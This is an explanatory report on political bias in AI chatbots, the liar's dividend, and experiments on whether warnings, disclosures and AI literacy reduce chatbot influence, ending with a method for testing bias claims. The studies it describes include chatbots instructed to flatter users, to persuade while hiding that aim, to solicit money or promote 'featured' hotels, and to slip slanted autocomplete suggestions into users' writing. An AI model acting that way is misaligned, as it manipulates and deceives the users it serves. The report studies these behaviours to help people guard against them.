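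Other companies have built chatbots for people who distrust the mainstream ones. Brookings tested two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, and rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20. So it had swapped one slant for another, and it was unreliable too, as its answers to 42.5% of the questions changed when Brookings repeated them. (These results also clash with the *Post*'s test, in which Arya mostly argued for the left.)

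Truth Search runs on Perplexity's technology, and the main change Brookings could see was in its sources. It cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often articles with little connection to the question. It still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Anyone who left ChatGPT for Truth Search to escape left-wing answers would have got different citations, but the politics of the answers would probably have been much the same. Such citations can raise trust without improving the answers.

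There is decent evidence, then, that these products don't deliver neutrality, but very little on whether accusations of bias win them customers. In He and colleagues' second experiment, where people could choose their bot, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing one and 64% of conservatives the right-wing one. People like a chatbot that shares their politics, and might do so even if nobody had accused ChatGPT of bias.

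### The liar's dividend

People can also exploit distrust of AI to deny things that really happened. Once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can say it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a calculation. Suppose a detector has found nothing wrong with a recording. The chance that the recording is genuine is then

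g(1 − f) ÷ [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s)]

where g is the share of such recordings that a voter believes are genuine, f is the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly flags, and s is the share of fakes that it catches. The liar's dividend is one minus this figure. If the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings, a voter who believes that 90% of recordings are genuine should give the denial about a 2% chance of being true. A voter who believes that only half are genuine should give it 18%. Somebody who exaggerates how common fakes are can therefore make every future denial more believable without faking anything.

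*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Participants learned of real cases in which politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, and most then read a made-up response from the politician. When the scandal was presented as a written report, a false claim of misinformation raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. These denials gained support even among voters from the other party, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They mostly failed against video, and a fact-check could eliminate the gain. The researchers generally found no loss of trust in the media.

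Video may no longer offer much protection. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an early 2024 study in which 182 people in Germany saw a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants rated the politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 after a claim that the clip was a deepfake, but at 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology. However, apologising also meant admitting to being drunk at work, and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Participants' belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap, so much of the rest may be due to the damage done by the admission.

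Denials can fail too. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a damaging recording in 2023. Many people didn't believe him, and one replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a denial may be useful in court even if nobody believes it, because it can delay a case and force the other side to pay for experts.

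Of these routes, the liar's dividend has the strongest experimental support, at least for written reports. None of the experiments involved chatbots, but a company could use the same defence against a screenshot of a bad answer. A screenshot is mostly text and easy to fake, so a false denial might work fairly well. Some denials will be true, and Perplexity may have been right to doubt that Cookie's conversation took place on its service. A shared link to the original conversation would settle many of these disputes.

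### Exploiting trust

Companies have more to gain from too much trust than from too little. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that political bias and flattery let chatbots manipulate users' opinions, often without the users noticing. It cites research in which chatbots were often better at changing people's minds on political issues than professional debaters with a financial incentive to win. A company that wanted to use this power would need unsuspecting users. Results from He and colleagues suggest that many users would remain unsuspecting, since people followed wrong verdicts even from bots whose politics they could see.

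A company can also raise trust in a chatbot without improving its answers, for example by giving it a warmer manner, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, or by advertising it as neutral. If it is wrong to lower people's trust by means unrelated to the quality of the answers, it is also wrong to raise it that way.

A company can use the idea of a folk theory to dismiss sound criticism. If users are wrong about why a chatbot gives bad answers, the company can correct their explanation and seem to have answered the whole complaint. In 2025 Anthropic denied throttling Claude but also confirmed that its answers had got worse, where a less careful company could have issued only the denial.

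### Accusation as a check on powerful firms

Some would say that outsiders should accuse AI companies freely, even without proof. The companies hold most of the evidence, so requiring proof for every complaint would protect the most secretive ones. Public complaints have also worked, as when xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after an outcry.

This argument is strong when accusers ask for evidence, weaker when they demand a particular answer, and weaker still when the accuser is a government that can cancel a contract. The "woke AI" order makes both kinds of demand. Vendors can meet its neutrality condition by being open about any ideological judgments, for example by disclosing a model's system prompt or test results, and under the budget office's memo agencies can ask for bias tests on paired political prompts. Users would benefit from these disclosures whatever their politics, provided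 they are made public. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The objection is fair, because a company can choose a test on which its model does well.

The October 2026 clause partly answers that objection because it lets the government run its own tests. But the government can test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. An official could use those powers to catch a real slant or to punish an accurate answer that the administration dislikes. Outsiders could more easily tell which had happened if the government published its prompts and scoring rules before testing and applied the same rules to every vendor.

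## Whether warnings, AI knowledge and disclosure help

Regulators, teachers and companies hope that warnings and disclosures will protect people from biased chatbots. They could help people notice that an answer is slanted, make them trust the chatbot less, or reduce how far the answer changes their minds. Studies often measure only one of these outcomes, but one can occur without the others. For example, someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still find the argument convincing, or say in a survey that they distrust chatbots and then do what one advises.

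### Noticing bias

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Half the participants were Democrats and half Republicans, and none knew which version they had. In one task, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted a plan, got the model's feedback and revised the plan.

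Democrats who used the conservative model cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. In a second task, about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, opinions also tended to move towards the model's side, though not in every group. Conversations averaged about five exchanges.

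Afterwards, 54% of the people who had talked to a biased model said it was likely or definitely biased. That figure alone doesn't show how well people detect bias, because some of those who talked to the neutral model may have said the same. The people who noticed the bias moved about as far as those who didn't. But only 101 people noticed, and the researchers could not randomly assign anyone to notice, so they could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

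The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices for the conservative model and a more equitable society for the liberal one. A person checking such answers for false statements might find none.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this kind of slant on its own. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Every summary was factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

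| Summary | Average opinion |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, with no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |

The gap between Wikipedia and the ordinary GPT-4o summary is small, at 0.14 standard deviations, and the Wikipedia baseline may have a slant of its own. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm views about them. Small shifts could add up over hundreds of questions, but the experiment did not test that. A person who reads only one summary has nothing to compare it with, so they are unlikely to notice its framing.

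People can miss bias even in words they add to their own writing. In the experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most of them thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and that most flatly rejected the idea that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

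### Labels and trust

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of these banners throughout the conversation:

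- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human;
- a warning that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong;
- the same warning, plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings about flattery reduced people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their inclination to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably made people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

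The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The longer warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as it reduced perceived objectivity (0.11). Only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the two effects are too similar to show that the warning changed one and not the other. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the data excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four results for the two flattery warnings met that standard. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly, though a large benefit is very unlikely.

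Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings had so little effect. Flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which none of the labels reduced. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but assume that the chatbot is right in their own case.

A disclaimer may not lower trust. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed or how credible people found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

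More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the data sources, though excluding those participants didn't change the result. The information about sunscreen was correct, so the disclaimer would have lowered people's trust in a sound answer if it had worked, and its failure did no harm here. The experiment included no wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether the disclaimer would help when the information is wrong.

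### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Other warnings have worked much better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that was trying to change their minds about housing policy or another political issue. Some participants first read a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning cut the change in people's views by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

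The warning reduced how far people moved by about two points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved by about eight points on average, so the reduction would be nearer a quarter than a half. "Roughly half" may therefore be too generous, although the two calculations weight issues differently and the eight-point average is very uncertain. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. People therefore resisted the chatbot more without a clear loss of trust in AI, the reverse of the pattern with the flattery labels.

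*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when users can read a system prompt. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no disclosure, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. Another third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and their support rose by 13.1 points. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

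The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, at least 98% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for written messages in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. That rule may serve other purposes, but these results give no reason to expect it to protect people from slanted arguments.

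These experiments used different tasks, so their results are hard to combine:

| What people saw | View of the chatbot, or of AI | Influence on the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A label saying "AI" | No clear change | No clear change |
| A warning that the chatbot may flatter | Slightly worse | No clear change |
| A warning about biased writing suggestions | Not reported | No clear change |
| A warning that people can prompt AI to persuade | No clear change | Down by roughly half |
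| The chatbot's instructions to persuade | More manipulative and colder | Down by half |

One plausible explanation is that people resist influence when they learn it has a purpose. The two successful messages said that someone wanted, or might want, to change the user's mind. The flattery labels described a habit but gave no motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's reminder that no AI is perfectly neutral also mentioned no purpose, and it had no detectable effect either. Another explanation is that people find it easier to argue against an open case for a housing policy than to discount a compliment or a phrase they have already put in their own essay. No experiment in this group tested the same warning against all these kinds of influence, so it is too early to choose between the explanations.

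If purpose is what matters, these warnings may do little about most political slant, which may have no purpose. The ordinary GPT-4o summaries of the Seattle strike leaned left even though the model had no instructions to persuade anyone, so a truthful disclosure could not have revealed a plan to persuade.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about AI than the general population seemed slightly less affected by the biased models. The difference was clear only for Democrats on topics that conservatives tend to favour, with two weaker hints in the budget task. With so many comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, or it could be due to something else about people who consider themselves knowledgeable.

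Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, directly tested whether teaching people about language models helps, in a study of 274 American adults. About half played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next token, imitating good replies, and picking the reply that raters would prefer. Their tutorial also included examples of stereotypes and manipulation. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels.

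The tutorial reduced the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42%, which means the share of people who did so fell by less than 42%. For example, if half of the video group had gone along with it, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The interval around the estimate runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about two thirds. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a general loss of trust doesn't explain why the tutorial group resisted more.

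Persuasion was lower in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, where resistance is not clearly an improvement. Among people who agreed to pay, the tutorial group gave more to the charity ($71.81 versus $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 versus $60.82). These differences may reflect better judgment, but they come from small groups of people whom the chatbot had already persuaded.

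Results from schools conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had them solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. The text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong suggestions, but it made them ignore more of the right ones.

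*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI literacy recalibrates trust instead of raising it. By its account, novices tend to reject AI outright, people with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. Much depends on what a course teaches, because someone can learn that a model predicts tokens and still not know which way a given chatbot leans on rent control.

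Training people to probe a chatbot seems more promising, since untrained users are often reassured by a few answers that seem unbiased. However, there is little evidence that such training works. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 university educators through a course in which they built and tested their own chatbots. The researchers analysed more than 17,000 messages and found that the educators' tests did not match how people later used the chatbots. The course did not focus on political bias, and no study reviewed here has measured whether training helps ordinary users detect it.

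### When warnings also reduce belief in true claims

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020), a study of social media, found that a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both false and true headlines. Tags on particular false headlines lowered belief in those headlines without affecting belief in untagged true headlines.

The successful chatbot warnings could have the same drawback. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence. Those who read its instructions may have resisted sound evidence along with spin. Stable trust in AI as a whole doesn't rule this out, because a person can keep the same general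 opinion of AI and still reject a true statement.

A general warning also lowers trust in reliable and unreliable answers alike. Suppose a user trusts every answer from the earlier chatbot at 0.9, though it was right 95% of the time on spreadsheet formulas and 60% of the time on planning rules. This gives a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better). A general warning that reduces the user's trust to 0.7 improves the score slightly, to 0.180. If the user instead learns how often the chatbot is right on planning and lowers their trust only there, to 0.6, the score improves to 0.145. The same general warning would harm a more cautious user. If their trust in every answer fell from 0.7 to 0.5, their score would worsen from 0.180 to 0.250.

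### Facts about a particular system

Links to sources can help people separate good answers from bad ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. But links only help if users open them, and most of the people CNTI interviewed did not open them. Links are also a poor check on framing, because a one-sided answer can cite accurate pages.

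A published score for bias or accuracy would give people a fact about a system, but usable scores are rare. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a result of 85% on a standard benchmark means little to an everyday user, and recommends simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. For political slant, a summary would have to name the task. "Treats matching requests about the two parties equally 89% of the time" is much more useful to someone who wants a persuasive essay than to someone who wants a policy recommendation.

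People may also misread an accuracy score. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants thought a fact-checking system was less biased when told it was more accurate. But an accurate system can still be biased, since it could be right about every claim it checks but check only one party's claims. Participants also saw less bias in a system described as 97% accurate and industry-leading than in one described only as 97% accurate, although "industry-leading" gave them no information about bias. The accuracy figures had more effect on people who already trusted AI, and a sceptic might dismiss a company's score.

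Disclosing a chatbot's values may reduce reliance too. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on an AI writing tool after reading about values it might have. Less reliance is an improvement only if people were relying on the tool too much.

Publishing system prompts has the best support of these disclosures, with two reservations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants short, blunt instructions on a card just before the conversation. A real system prompt can run to thousands of words on a page that few users will visit, so journalists and researchers would probably have to read it for them. Companies can also publish a false or incomplete prompt, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

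### How to check a claim of bias

Someone who encounters a claim of bias, such as that a chatbot is "biased against Republicans", can learn a fair amount in an hour or two.

1. State the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. For example: "When I ask for a party's worst policy failures, this chatbot is harsher on the Republicans." Decide before starting what will count as harsher, such as a longer list or fewer words of mitigation.
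2. Vary the prompt. Cover many topics and word the request in several ways, because the structure of a prompt can itself produce apparent bias, as *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* warns. Avoid tight word limits and forced choices unless the complaint is about those. Don't reveal your own politics, and switch off any memory of earlier chats.
3. Swap the parties and change nothing else. Choose requests that make equal sense for both. A question about a scandal that involved only one party has no fair counterpart.
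4. Repeat each request in a new conversation. Several runs of one pair show whether that result is stable, but they can't replace more pairs. With 20 different pairs and no ties, an even-handed chatbot would favour one side or the other in 15 or more only about 4% of the time. If possible, hide the party names and ask someone with opposite politics to judge the replies.
5. Put the same pairs to another company's chatbot. If both favour the same side, check again that the requests really match, then consider a common cause. If only one does, the complaint is about that chatbot and not about AI.
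6. Limit the conclusion to what you tested. It might read: "In December, the free version of chatbot A was harsher on the Republicans in 16 of 20 pairs about policy failures, and chatbot B in 11." This supports an effect claim about A on one kind of request. It leaves open what caused the difference, whether anyone intended it, and how A answers questions about medicine. B isn't cleared either, since a chatbot that was harsher on the Republicans in 60% of all such pairs would score 11 or lower about 40% of the time.
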